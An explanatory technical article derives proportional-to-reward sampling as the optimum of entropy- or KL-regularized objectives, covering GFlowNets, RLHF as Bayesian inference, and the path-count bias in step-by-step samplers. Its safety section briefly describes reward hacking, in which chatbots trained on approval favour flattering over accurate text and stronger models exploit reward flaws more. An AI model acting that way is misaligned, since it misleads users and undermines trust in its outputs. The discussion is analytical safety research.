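# Sampling in proportion to reward and its equivalence to entropy-regularized optimization

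## What does it mean to sample in proportion to reward?

Sampling in proportion to reward means choosing among options at random, with each option's probability equal to its share of the total reward. Maximization, the more familiar rule, instead picks the option with the highest reward. Physicists have used a form of the sampling rule since the nineteenth century to calculate how likely a system is to be in each of its possible states. Several machine learning methods train models to sample this way. Some proposals for safer AI also use the rule, on the grounds that a system that samples may exploit errors in its reward less thoroughly than one that maximizes.

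Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by scoring what it does. The reward R(x) is a non-negative number that scores an object x, which can be an action, a molecule, a sentence or a scientific theory. A policy π assigns a probability to each object. Some policies put all their probability on a single object, so they always choose that object.

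Take four objects, A, B, C and D, with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4. A maximizer returns D every time. A proportional sampler returns A with probability 0.1, B with 0.2, C with 0.3 and D with 0.4, because the rewards add up to 10 and each object gets its own share of the ten. In symbols,

π(x) = R(x) / Z, where Z = Σ R(x), the sum over all objects.

Z is the normalizing constant, the sum of the rewards of all the objects, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add to one. Z is easy to compute for four objects but infeasible to compute for all the molecules that a chemist might build, so much of the technical work on proportional sampling consists of ways to avoid computing it.

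A maximizer uses only the ranking of the rewards, while the sampler also uses their ratios. If D's reward rises from 4 to 400, the maximizer still returns D, but the sampler's probability of returning D rises from 0.4 to about 0.985. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the sampler's probabilities unchanged, but adding ten to every reward flattens them to 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28. So a reward meant for proportional sampling needs a meaningful zero, and an item with twice the reward of another must be one we want to sample twice as often.

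Drug discovery provided one reason to sample objects other than the best one. In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), Bengio, Jain and colleagues wanted to propose large batches of molecules for laboratory testing. Their reward was an approximate substitute for much more expensive tests, such as a simulation of how well a small molecule binds to a protein. Ordinary reinforcement learning tended to settle on one molecule or a handful, which is a poor use of a batch when the score is uncertain. They introduced the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which builds an object step by step and is trained to make each finished object appear with probability proportional to its reward. In a follow-up, *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021), Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues contrast this with reward maximization, describing a GFlowNet as matching the reward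 function in probability.

### The Boltzmann distribution

The physical version of the rule is the Boltzmann distribution. A system that exchanges heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature T is in a state with energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is a constant that converts temperature into units of energy. Lower-energy states are more likely, and the temperature determines by how much. A state with kT more energy than another is about 2.7 times less likely. At low temperatures, nearly all the probability is on the lowest-energy state, and the probabilities even out as the temperature rises.

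Reward is related to energy in physics by R(x) = exp(−energy), with energy measured in units of kT, so high reward means low energy. In the example, A has energy 0 and D has energy −1.386, and the Boltzmann distribution over the four energies again gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. D's negative energy does not matter, because adding a constant to every energy multiplies every reward by the same factor, which cancels on division by Z. The letter Z comes from physics, where this sum is called the partition function.

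It is usually easier to work with the logarithm. The log-reward is r(x) = log R(x), with the natural logarithm, and it equals minus the energy. For the four objects it is 0, 0.693, 1.099 and 1.386. (An object with zero reward has a log-reward of minus infinity, and the sampler never returns it.) A Boltzmann policy with temperature λ is then

π(x) = exp(r(x)/λ) / Z = R(x)^(1/λ) / Z,

where Z is now the sum of the new weights. At λ = 1 this is proportional sampling. Lower temperatures raise the rewards to a higher power and so sharpen the preference for the best object:

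| Temperature λ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.163 | 0.230 | 0.282 | 0.325 |
| 1 (proportional sampling) | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.133 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.946 |

As λ approaches zero, the policy becomes reward maximization, and as λ grows to infinity, it becomes uniform sampling. Proportional sampling is the case λ = 1, between these limits. This value is not mathematically special, because we could square the rewards and define the result as a new reward.

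### Entropy, KL divergence and the base distribution

Two quantities describe how far a policy is from always doing the same thing, or from doing what some other policy does. The first is entropy, which measures how spread out a policy is:

H(π) = −Σ π(x) log π(x).

The entropy of a policy π is the average of −log π(x) over objects x drawn from π. A policy that always returns D has entropy 0. A uniform draw from four objects has the maximum entropy for four objects, log 4, or 1.3863 nats (the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms). The proportional sampler's entropy is 1.2799 nats, the same as a uniform draw from about 3.6 objects. By this measure, it is much closer to the uniform draw than to the maximizer.

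The second quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence for short, which compares a policy with a reference. The reference is the base distribution, π0. It might be a uniform draw, a prior belief, or the behavior of a language model before some further round of training. The formula is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(x) log( π(x) / π0(x) ).

The ratio inside the logarithm is how many times more likely an object is under the policy than under the base distribution. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio over objects sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and infinite if the policy gives positive probability to any object that has zero probability under the base distribution.

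With a uniform base distribution, every π0(x) in the example is 0.25. The proportional sampler gives A a lower probability (0.1) and D a higher one (0.4), and its KL divergence from uniform is 0.1064 nats. The maximizer's is 1.3863 nats. When the base is uniform over four objects, the KL divergence equals log 4 minus the entropy, which for the sampler is 1.3863 − 1.2799 = 0.1064. This identity requires a uniform base. KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments, and swapping the sampler and the uniform distribution gives 0.1218 nats.

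A base distribution can also enter the sampling rule itself. Proportional sampling then means

π(x) = π0(x) R(x) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(x) R(x).

Suppose the base distribution favors the low-reward objects and gives A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying these by the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, which add to 2, so the sampler returns the four objects with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. D has four times A's reward but a quarter of its base probability, so the two are equally likely to be sampled. With a uniform base, the sampling probabilities are proportional to reward alone.

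### Why the difference matters for safety

A reward is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to measure. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe two correlated objectives, one that people want but cannot formalize and one that they can formalize. Optimizing the formalized objective improves the intended one for a while, but then the correlation breaks down, and the intended objective gets worse while the formalized one keeps improving. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They illustrate it with a story they acknowledge is apocryphal, about a factory that was given a quota for the number of nails and made vast quantities of tiny, useless ones.

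Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the molecule paper, gave a statistical account of the same failure in a 2023 talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*. He explained that an estimate of the reward can look close to the true reward on a random sample of points, but a search for the highest estimate ends up where the estimate is too high, at something "too good to be true". For example, developers train chatbots partly on human approval, and flattering text often scores better than accurate text. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio adds that a larger model, trained longer, searches better. If so, a flaw in the reward does more harm as models improve.

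Suppose that D's reward of 4 in the running example is a mistake and D is worthless. The maximizer returns D every time, whereas the proportional sampler returns it 40 percent of the time, which is better but still not safe.

Bengio, however, is mainly interested in using sampling to generate theories. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. It has a world model, which generates theories to account for the data, and an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories. The world model samples theories from a Bayesian posterior, which weights each theory by its prior probability times its likelihood. The prior favors short theories, falling exponentially with the number of bits needed to write a theory down. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if the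 theory is true.

This is proportional sampling with a base distribution, where the prior is π0 and the likelihood is R. In the 2023 talk, Bengio included both in the reward, which gives the same distribution, and proposed using GFlowNets to sample from it. When the proposal appeared, there was little evidence that this works at scale. According to the proposal, researchers had tried these methods only on narrow theories, short enough for a network far smaller than the leading models to generate.

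An example from the talk shows the benefit of averaging over theories. A robot stands before two doors, and two equally likely theories fit everything it has seen. Under the first theory, the left door kills people and the right door leads to cake. Under the second, the left door leads to cake and the right door to nothing of note. A learner that picks one theory arbitrarily will pick the second half the time and go left. The first theory will be true in half of those cases, so people die with probability one quarter. A learner that considers both theories goes right, which is harmless under both. Averaging helps in the same way if the four objects are theories with posterior weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and only C predicts that some action is harmful. Keeping only the most probable theory, D, gives a harm estimate of zero, while averaging gives 0.3, which is enough for a cautious overseer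 to block the action.

Standard training gives a learner no reason to keep several theories when one fits the data just as well. Bengio and colleagues liken this to the difference between reward maximization, which can converge on any one policy that does well locally, and reward matching "with maximum entropy regularization", which tries to find all the ways in which the reward can be high. They also expect more computing power to make the Scientist AI safer by bringing it closer to the one correct posterior, whereas it would make a maximizer better at finding flaws.

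*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, somewhat different design. Its central component is a Predictor that outputs probabilities for statements instead of sampling theories. A second component, the Explainer, still samples candidate explanations, which the Predictor evaluates and averages over. The target is still the Bayesian posterior, and the training objective must have the posterior as its only minimum.

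AI safety researchers call a method mild optimization if it seeks better outcomes but deliberately stops short of the maximum. The best-known example is the quantilizer, which draws at random from the top fraction of a base distribution.

Proportional sampling is the exact solution of a maximization problem, although its advocates present it as an alternative to maximizing reward. Of all possible policies, the proportional sampler has the highest expected log-reward plus entropy or, when there is a base distribution, the highest expected log-reward minus KL divergence from that base. This is a fact about the finished policy, separate from the fact that training any neural network means minimizing some loss. The phrase "maximum entropy regularization" alludes to it, and Bengio told an audience in 2023 that GFlowNets are close to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds an entropy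 bonus to the usual reward. But if the sampler is an optimizer of this kind, any safety advantage it has over a maximizer must come from the added term, and it is far from obvious that a bonus for randomness, or a penalty for straying from a base distribution, is enough to provide one.

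## Why is proportional sampling the optimum of a regularized objective?

The proof needs only the definitions of entropy and KL divergence. Write π* for the proportional sampler, so that π*(x) = R(x)/Z, and let π be any policy over the same objects. The KL divergence of π from π* is

KL(π‖π*) = Σ π(x) log( π(x) / π*(x) )

= Σ π(x) log π(x) − Σ π(x) log R(x) + log Z

= −H(π) − E_π[log R] + log Z.

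The second line replaces π*(x) with R(x)/Z and splits the logarithm. (The log Z comes out of the sum because the probabilities π(x) add to one.) In the third line, E_π[log R] is the average log-reward of objects drawn from π. Rearranging gives

E_π[log R] + H(π) = log Z − KL(π‖π*).

The left side is the objective, expected log-reward plus entropy. On the right, log Z is the same for every policy, so a policy scores higher only if its divergence from π* is smaller.

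That divergence is never negative, a fact that mathematicians call Gibbs' inequality. It follows from log t ≤ t − 1, which is an equality only at t = 1. Put t = π*(x)/π(x) and average over the objects that π can return:

−KL(π‖π*) = Σ π(x) log( π*(x)/π(x) ) ≤ Σ π(x) ( π*(x)/π(x) − 1 ) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

Both inequalities become equalities only if π*(x) = π(x) for every object. So the proportional sampler is the unique best policy, and its score is log Z.

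For the four objects with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4, log Z is log 10, or 2.3026:

| Policy | Expected log-reward | Entropy | Score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1.0227 | 1.2799 | 2.3026 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.7945 | 1.3863 | 2.1808 | 0.1218 |
| Always D | 1.3863 | 0 | 1.3863 | 0.9163 |

Each shortfall equals that policy's KL divergence from the proportional sampler. For the policy that always returns D, it is −log 0.4.

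Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, proves a more general version with Lagrange multipliers, which makes it easier to see why the answer is proportional. Adding a little probability to object x changes the score at the rate log R(x) − log π(x) − 1. At the optimum these rates must be equal, because otherwise moving probability from one object to another would raise the score. So log R(x) − log π(x) is the same for every object, which means π is proportional to R. In the example the common value is 2.303. For D, this is the sum of a log-reward of 1.386 and 0.916 from −log 0.4, while A has a log-reward of 0, so the whole amount comes from −log 0.1.

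Proportional sampling maximizes the expected logarithm of the reward plus entropy, E[log R] + H, which is easy to misremember as E[R] + H. The same proof with exp(R) in place of R shows that the optimum of E[R] + H is proportional to exp(R(x)). That policy returns the four objects with probabilities 0.032, 0.087, 0.237 and 0.644, and it scores 4.440 on E[R] + H, while the proportional sampler scores 4.280. Multiplying every reward by ten, as a change of units might, does not affect the proportional sampler, but it makes the optimum of E[R] + H return D more than 99.99 percent of the time.

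### Adding a base distribution and a temperature

The general objective replaces the entropy with a penalty for moving away from a base distribution π0, and gives the penalty a weight λ:

maximize E_π[r] − λ KL(π‖π0), where r(x) = log R(x).

The optimum is

π*(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/λ) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(x) exp(r(x)/λ),

and the proof is the same as before. Expanding KL(π‖π*) now gives KL(π‖π0) − E_π[r]/λ + log Z, and multiplying by λ and rearranging gives

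E_π[r] − λ KL(π‖π0) = λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π*).

Papers on language models usually write r for the score from a reward model and use it directly in this objective. In the terms used so far, that score is a log-reward, so the optimum weights each response by exp(r/λ) rather than by r. At λ = 0.1, a response that scores one point higher than another gets e^10 (about 22,000) times the weight.

Take the base distribution from before, which gives A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1:

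| Temperature λ | A | B | C | D | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.377 | 0.303 | 0.211 | 0.108 | 0.579 |
| 1 (proportional sampling) | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.240 | 0.360 | 0.320 | 0.805 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.101 | 0.896 | 1.167 |

At high temperatures the penalty dominates and the optimum stays near the base distribution. At low temperatures the optimum approaches always returning D, the object with the highest reward, even though the base rarely returns it. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Soft Policy Optimization* that as the temperature falls, the best score, λ log Z, rises from the average log-reward under the base (0.566 here) to the highest log-reward of any object (1.386). At λ = 1, the policy that always returns D scores −0.916, worse than the 0.566 from leaving the base distribution unchanged.

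When several objects tie for the highest reward, any distribution over them maximizes expected reward. Adding a KL penalty with any positive weight λ makes the optimum unique. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyzes this for a checker that marks each answer right or wrong. Without the penalty, a policy that always repeats one right answer is as good as a policy that spreads its probability over all the right answers. As λ approaches zero, the optimum of the penalized objective approaches the base distribution restricted to right answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

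Entropy is the special case of a uniform base. A lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the relation explicit:

−KL(π‖π0) = H(π) + Σ π(x) log π0(x).

With a uniform base, the last sum is a constant, as it was for the four objects, so the KL penalty and the entropy bonus have the same optimum. If π0 is not uniform, the sum depends on the policy, but we can include it in the reward. At λ = 1, an entropy bonus with reward π0(x)R(x) gives the same objective as a KL penalty with reward R(x).

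### When the result holds

Z must be positive and finite. With finitely many objects and finite rewards, this fails only if every reward is zero. With infinitely many objects, Z can easily be infinite. For example, if the objects are the positive integers and each has reward 1, the rewards sum to infinity and no distribution is proportional to them. A base distribution usually fixes this, because its probabilities sum to one and so any reward with an upper bound gives a finite Z. Fan and Dymetman both assume such a bound.

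Even when Z is finite, the sampler's score can be undefined. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) adds a second condition, that the average absolute log-reward under the optimum be finite. The entropy version needs a similar condition. For example, if each integer n ≥ 2 has reward 1/(n (log n)²), the rewards have a finite sum, so the proportional sampler exists. But its entropy is infinite and its expected log-reward is minus infinity, so its score is undefined. Other policies still have scores arbitrarily close to log Z. This problem doesn't arise for a language model with a cap on response length, because it has only finitely many possible responses.

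A policy that returns a zero-reward object with positive probability scores minus infinity, so the optimum never returns one. *Information on trajectories* (Balsubramani, 2026) uses the case where every reward is 0 or 1 to recover ordinary conditioning. If only C and D have reward 1, the optimum under the base distribution above returns C two thirds of the time and D one third, as if we had drawn from the base and thrown away every A and B. The optimum also never returns an object that has zero probability under the base, however high its reward, because the penalty would be infinite.

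### Bayes' rule and control as inference

A Bayesian posterior over theories, as in the Scientist AI, is proportional sampling with the prior as π0 and the likelihood as R. Bayes' rule divides their product by Z, which is then the overall probability of the data. The posterior is therefore the distribution that maximizes expected log-likelihood minus KL divergence from the prior. (Whether that makes a Bayesian reasoner an optimizer in any worrying sense is a separate matter.)

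With the prior 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and likelihoods 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the posterior scores log 0.2, or −1.609. Putting all the probability on D, the theory that fits the data best, scores −3.219. Statisticians call the score the evidence lower bound, because no distribution scores higher than the log-probability of the evidence. When they cannot compute a posterior, they often use variational inference, which approximates it with the highest-scoring distribution in a manageable family.

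When the reward is a likelihood, setting the temperature λ to 0.1 raises that likelihood to the tenth power, which is what Bayes' rule would give after ten independent repetitions of the same data. So λ = 1 is special in this case, because any other value overcounts or undercounts the evidence.

The result is much older than machine learning. In thermodynamics, a system's free energy is F = E − TS, where E is its average energy, T its temperature and S its entropy, and the Boltzmann distribution minimizes F. If log-reward equals −energy/kT, the score in the proof is −F/kT, so maximizing the score minimizes the free energy. Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan gave a version for general probability measures in 1975. *Partitioning a macroscopic system into independent subsystems* (2017) describes their version as a generalization of the thermodynamic relation. Balsubramani writes their formula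 as an equality that holds for every distribution with a finite score, whereas textbooks often state only the maximum.

Control theorists and reinforcement learning researchers arrived at the same mathematics by treating the choice of actions as Bayesian inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews this work and traces it to Emanuel Todorov, Brian Ziebart, Hilbert Kappen and Marc Toussaint, among others. The method adds an imaginary yes-or-no observation, "this action was optimal", and sets its probability to exp(r). Because a probability cannot exceed one, r cannot be positive, but subtracting the maximum from every r ensures this without changing the answer. Bayesian inference then gives the probability of each sequence of actions, given that every action in it was optimal. In a deterministic environment, the resulting distribution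 maximizes expected reward plus entropy.

In an environment with chance events, inference of this kind can favor bad gambles. Suppose one action gives r = 5 for certain and another gives r = 10 with probability 0.01 and r = −10 otherwise. (The rewards can be positive here because subtracting a constant from all of them doesn't affect the comparison.) The gamble's average reward is −9.8, but conditioning on success scores it by the logarithm of the average of exp(r), which is about 5.4, so the inference prefers it to the certain 5. In effect, it treats the lucky outcome as more likely than it is. Levine's correction holds the environment's probabilities fixed and lets only the policy vary, which restores the ordinary average over chance events.

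### Fine-tuning language models as Bayesian inference

Developers commonly adapt a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to maximize that reward minus a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this method was very popular, but the reason for the penalty was not widely understood. They explained it by treating the original model as a prior and exp(r/λ) as evidence about what people want, which makes the ideal fine-tuned model the posterior. They treated a whole response as a single object, setting aside how the model builds it word by word.

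They argue against leaving out the penalty even when the reward model and exploration are perfect, because maximizing expected reward alone puts all the probability on the single best response, or on several if they tie. They cite studies of translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation in which reward maximization made text less fluent and less varied. They concede that people sometimes want only a single best answer, as in translation and summarization, but even then a full distribution can be used to measure the model's uncertainty.

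Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that reinforcement learning degenerates without a divergence term, while methods that minimize a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well, so the success comes from the divergence. I would not put much weight on this argument, because the identity also lets us write divergence minimization as regularized reinforcement learning.

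One can include the penalty in the reward and keep the older description of the objective as reward maximization. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that it doesn't explain why one would choose that reward.

The more useful part of their proposal separates the choice of a target distribution from the choice of how to approximate it. Either can fail on its own, since a poor reward model defines the wrong target and weak training can miss a good one. The separation also allows other methods, such as drawing responses from the original model and discarding unacceptable ones, which needs no further training. But the Bayesian reading doesn't specify λ, so the strength of the "evidence" is a design choice. Korbak and colleagues also note that it doesn't explain why, in earlier experiments, expected reward rose roughly as the square root of the KL divergence during training.

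Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), centers on this idea and treats alignment as conditioning a prior on evidence about human preferences. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list prompting and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as ways to condition a predictive model, but they are unsure whether models trained on human feedback still fit that description.

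Cohen and colleagues, at Meta, later used the identity to train models on programming problems, with r = 0 for a program that passes every test and r = −1 for one that fails. At a low temperature, the target distribution consists almost entirely of correct programs, in their original proportions. Their method beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which variety should increase. They called the identity "remarkable" and had not found it in the literature on soft reinforcement learning, although Korbak and colleagues had derived it, up to a constant, three years earlier.

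Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve agents built on commercial models whose weights they could not change, so their method in *Agentic Monte Carlo* does not train the language model. It runs several copies of an agent in parallel, uses a small trained model to estimate how well each is likely to do, and periodically drops weak runs and duplicates strong ones. With enough copies and accurate estimates, the surviving runs approximate draws from the posterior. On shopping, science and crafting tasks, the method beat prompting, and with enough computation it also beat a reinforcement learning baseline that had access to model weights.

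In *GIST*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the distance from the optimum to choose which training data to keep. They keep the unlikely tokens (words or word fragments) of correct answers and the likely tokens of incorrect ones, where, by their analysis, most of the mismatch lies. In one comparison on school mathematics problems, this gave higher accuracy than training on every candidate answer, with 66.6 percent fewer tokens.

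### The optimum and what training reaches

The optimum described above is the best among all possible policies, but a real model can represent only some of them, and training finds only some of those. Fan states that the equivalence concerns the target, which practical algorithms may not reach. Developers also can't check whether a model has reached it by listing every response, because there are too many. Some recent training methods for long reasoning drop the KL penalty entirely, as Dymetman notes, so the theorem doesn't give this target for them.

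A policy can also score high without sampling all objects in proportion to reward. A policy that never returns A but samples B, C and D in proportion to their rewards scores log 9, or 2.197, which is higher than the 2.181 of the uniform policy, which covers every object. In general, a policy that samples in proportion to reward from objects holding 99 percent of the total reward scores only 0.01 nats below the optimum, no matter how many objects it leaves out.

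Dymetman built a toy model to show how far the trained policy can be from the target. The model generates sequences of three symbols from a three-symbol alphabet, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The base model generates a correct sequence about 35 percent of the time. In the policy being trained, the third symbol depends only on the second, so the policy cannot represent the target. At λ = 0.2, it puts 97 percent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol throughout. At λ = 0.1, it puts 97 percent on a single sequence. The ideal policy would spread its probability over all nine correct sequences, with about 49 percent on the six that do not repeat one symbol throughout.

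Reversing the KL divergence avoids that collapse but can lower accuracy. KL(π*‖π) is infinite if π omits anything that the target π* returns, so minimizing it rewards coverage. Fan shows that training on the base model's own responses, each weighted by exp(r/λ), minimizes this divergence. If the model can represent the target, both directions have the same optimum. In the toy model the optima differ, and the policy that best covers the correct sequences is right only about 39 percent of the time, barely better than the base.

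Dymetman also gave the toy policy enough capacity to represent the target and trained it with exact gradients, starting from the base model. It still collapsed at low temperatures, so limited capacity is not the only obstacle.

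## Does the equivalence hold when objects are built step by step?

The equivalence holds as long as every step has a predictable result and the reward includes a correction for objects that the sampler can build in more than one way. The proof in the previous section treated the choice of an object as a single draw. Few samplers work like that, because there are too many possible molecules or responses for a network to output a probability for each. A sampler usually starts from an empty object and adds one piece at a time. Training then has to find a rule for choosing each step so that the sampler produces finished objects in proportion to their reward.

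The possible constructions form a graph. Each node is a state, meaning a partly built or finished object, and each arrow is a step from one state to another. The start state, s0, is the empty object. If steps only add pieces, no path can return to a state it has left, so the graph has no loops. A forward policy P_F(s′|s) gives the probability of moving from state s to each next state s′. The probability of a path is the product of its step probabilities, and the probability of a finished object is the sum of the probabilities of all paths from s0 to that object.

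### The soft Bellman recursion

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximizes the expected sum of the step rewards plus λ times the policy's entropy at each state visited. The step rewards r(s→s′) are on the same scale as log-reward. In the simplest arrangement, the sampler receives log R(x) when it finishes object x and zero at every earlier step.

We can find the best policy by working backward from the finished objects. Let V(s) be the best total obtainable from state s onward, counting both reward and entropy, so that V(x) = log R(x) for a finished object. Then

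Q(s→s′) = r(s→s′) + V(s′),

V(s) = λ log Σ exp( Q(s→s′)/λ ), summing over the possible next states s′,

P_F(s′|s) = exp( (Q(s→s′) − V(s)) / λ ).

These are the soft Bellman equations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the value of its best option. Here it is the log-sum-exp of the values of all its options, which is never less than the highest value and exceeds it by more when several options are good. At λ = 1, a state with two options worth 0 each has a value of log 2, or 0.693, because choosing between them at random adds entropy. As λ approaches zero, the log-sum-exp approaches the maximum. The problem at each state is the single-step problem from the previous section, with Q in place of the log-reward.

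A sampler can choose among the four objects A, B, C and D, with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4, by first picking a pair, {A, B} or {C, D}, and then an object from that pair. At λ = 1, the first pair has value log(1 + 2) = log 3, the second log(3 + 4) = log 7, and the start log(3 + 7) = log 10. The sampler therefore picks the first pair with probability 0.3 and then A with probability 1/3, which gives A its correct share of 0.1. The other three objects also get their correct shares.

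This works in general because of a cancellation. When we multiply the step probabilities along a path, every intermediate value V(s) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving

probability of path = exp( (total log-scale reward on the path − V(s0)) / λ ),

where the total includes the final log R(x). Paths with the same total are equally likely. If the graph is a tree, only one path leads to each object, so at λ = 1 the probability of an object is R(x) divided by exp(V(s0)), and exp(V(s0)) must be Z for the probabilities to add to one.

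Writing text from left to right is the most familiar case of a tree, since a sequence of tokens has exactly one history. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) lists it among its examples. Because each sequence has only one history, the previous section's results on fine-tuning, which treated a whole response as one object, carry over to models that write one token at a time. But it matters what we count as the object. Bengio and colleagues, who introduced GFlowNets, point out that SMILES, chemists' text notation for molecules, can describe one molecule by several strings. A model that writes SMILES strings therefore samples from a tree in which several branches may end at the same molecule.

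### When several paths lead to the same object

Deleu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small graph for building molecules out of fragments. The start state s0 leads to s1 and s2. From s1 the sampler can reach the molecules x3 and x4, and from s2 it can reach x4 and x5. So there are two paths to x4 and one each to x3 and x5. A molecule can have two paths like this when it contains two fragments that the sampler can add in either order.

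If the molecules x3, x4 and x5 have rewards 1, 2 and 3, a proportional sampler should return them with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. With λ = 1 and no reward until the last step, the recursion gives s1 the value log(1 + 2) = log 3, s2 the value log(2 + 3) = log 5, and s0 the value log(3 + 5) = log 8. The policy therefore goes to s1 with probability 3/8 and to s2 with probability 5/8. It reaches x3 with probability 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/8 and x5 with probability 5/8 × 3/5 = 3/8. It reaches x4 with probability 1/4 through s1 and 1/4 through s2, for a total of 1/2, so it samples x4 more often than x5 even though x5 has the higher reward.

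The recursion counts the reward of x4 twice, once for each path, so the start has value log 8 instead of log 6. Bengio and colleagues proved that, in general, this policy returns x with probability proportional to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of paths that lead to x.

The factor n(x) comes from the entropy term in the objective. The entropies of the single steps add up to the entropy of the whole path, so the objective includes both the entropy of the finished object and the remaining uncertainty about how the sampler built it. For an object x with n(x) paths, this uncertainty can add as much as log n(x), and adding log n(x) to a log-reward is the same as multiplying the reward by n(x). The theorem from the previous section still holds for paths, but we wanted it to hold for objects.

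We can also describe the biased policy as an exact proportional sampler with an unintended base distribution. A uniform draw from the four paths in the example returns x3, x4 and x5 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Multiplying these by the rewards 1, 2 and 3 gives weights of 0.25, 1 and 0.75, which normalize to the same 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8. So a KL penalty toward an existing step-by-step sampler needs no correction for path counts if that sampler's own output is the intended base distribution. Its optimum is π0(x)R(x)/Z, where π0(x) is the total base probability of all paths to x. The bias is a problem when someone uses an entropy bonus and expects it to weight all objects equally.

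Path counts can be enormous. A set of k different parts that can be added in any order has k! paths, which is 120 for five parts and 3,628,800 for ten. If a ten-part set and a five-part set had equal rewards, the uncorrected policy would return the larger one about 30,000 times as often. Chemistry restricts the order in which fragments can attach, but Bengio and colleagues still expected larger molecules to be exponentially more likely than smaller ones. *Maximum entropy GFlowNets with soft Q-learning* (Mohammadpour, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a standard test problem, a 64-by-64 grid on which the sampler moves one cell right or up at a time. The far corner has 126!/(63! × 63!) paths, about 6 × 10^36, which is too large for a 64-bit integer, while a cell on the bottom edge has only one.

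Lowering the temperature reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. At temperature λ, the uncorrected policy gives each object the weight n(x)R(x)^(1/λ), so a low enough λ lets the reward outweigh any fixed path count n(x). In the example, x5 becomes more likely than x4 once λ falls below about 0.58, but the policy is then sampling from a sharpened version of the reward that the path counts still distort.

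The bias was one reason for inventing GFlowNets. Bengio and colleagues proposed them to correct it on graphs where several paths lead to the same object, and proved that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives the right distribution on trees. *GFlowNet Foundations* later concluded that the two methods are equivalent only on trees, according to Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), who refuted that conclusion in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*. The proof about n(x) was correct, but it assumed no reward for intermediate steps, and other choices of reward are possible.

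### Flows and the backward policy

The correction uses an idea from GFlowNets. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio et al.) compares the sampler to a stream of particles that enter at the start state and move step by step until they reach a finished object. The flow F(s) is the amount that passes through state s, and F(s→s′) is the amount that moves from s to s′. At every partly built object, the flow in must equal the flow out, and the flow into each finished object must equal its reward.

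A sampler that follows the stream takes each step with probability

P_F(s′|s) = F(s→s′) / F(s).

The total flow leaving s0 is the sum of all the rewards, Z. R(x) of this flow arrives at x, so the sampler returns x with probability R(x)/Z however many paths lead there. In the example, 6 units leave s0, of which 1 arrives at x3, 2 at x4 and 3 at x5.

The rewards alone do not determine how much of x4's flow comes through s1 and how much through s2. The backward policy P_B settles this by giving a probability to each possible previous state:

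P_B(s|s′) = F(s→s′) / F(s′).

If each way into x4 has probability 1/2, one unit comes from s1 and one from s2. Then s1 carries 1 + 1 = 2 units and s2 carries 1 + 3 = 4. The forward policy goes to s1 with probability 2/6 and to s2 with probability 4/6, and from there it reaches the molecules in the target proportions.

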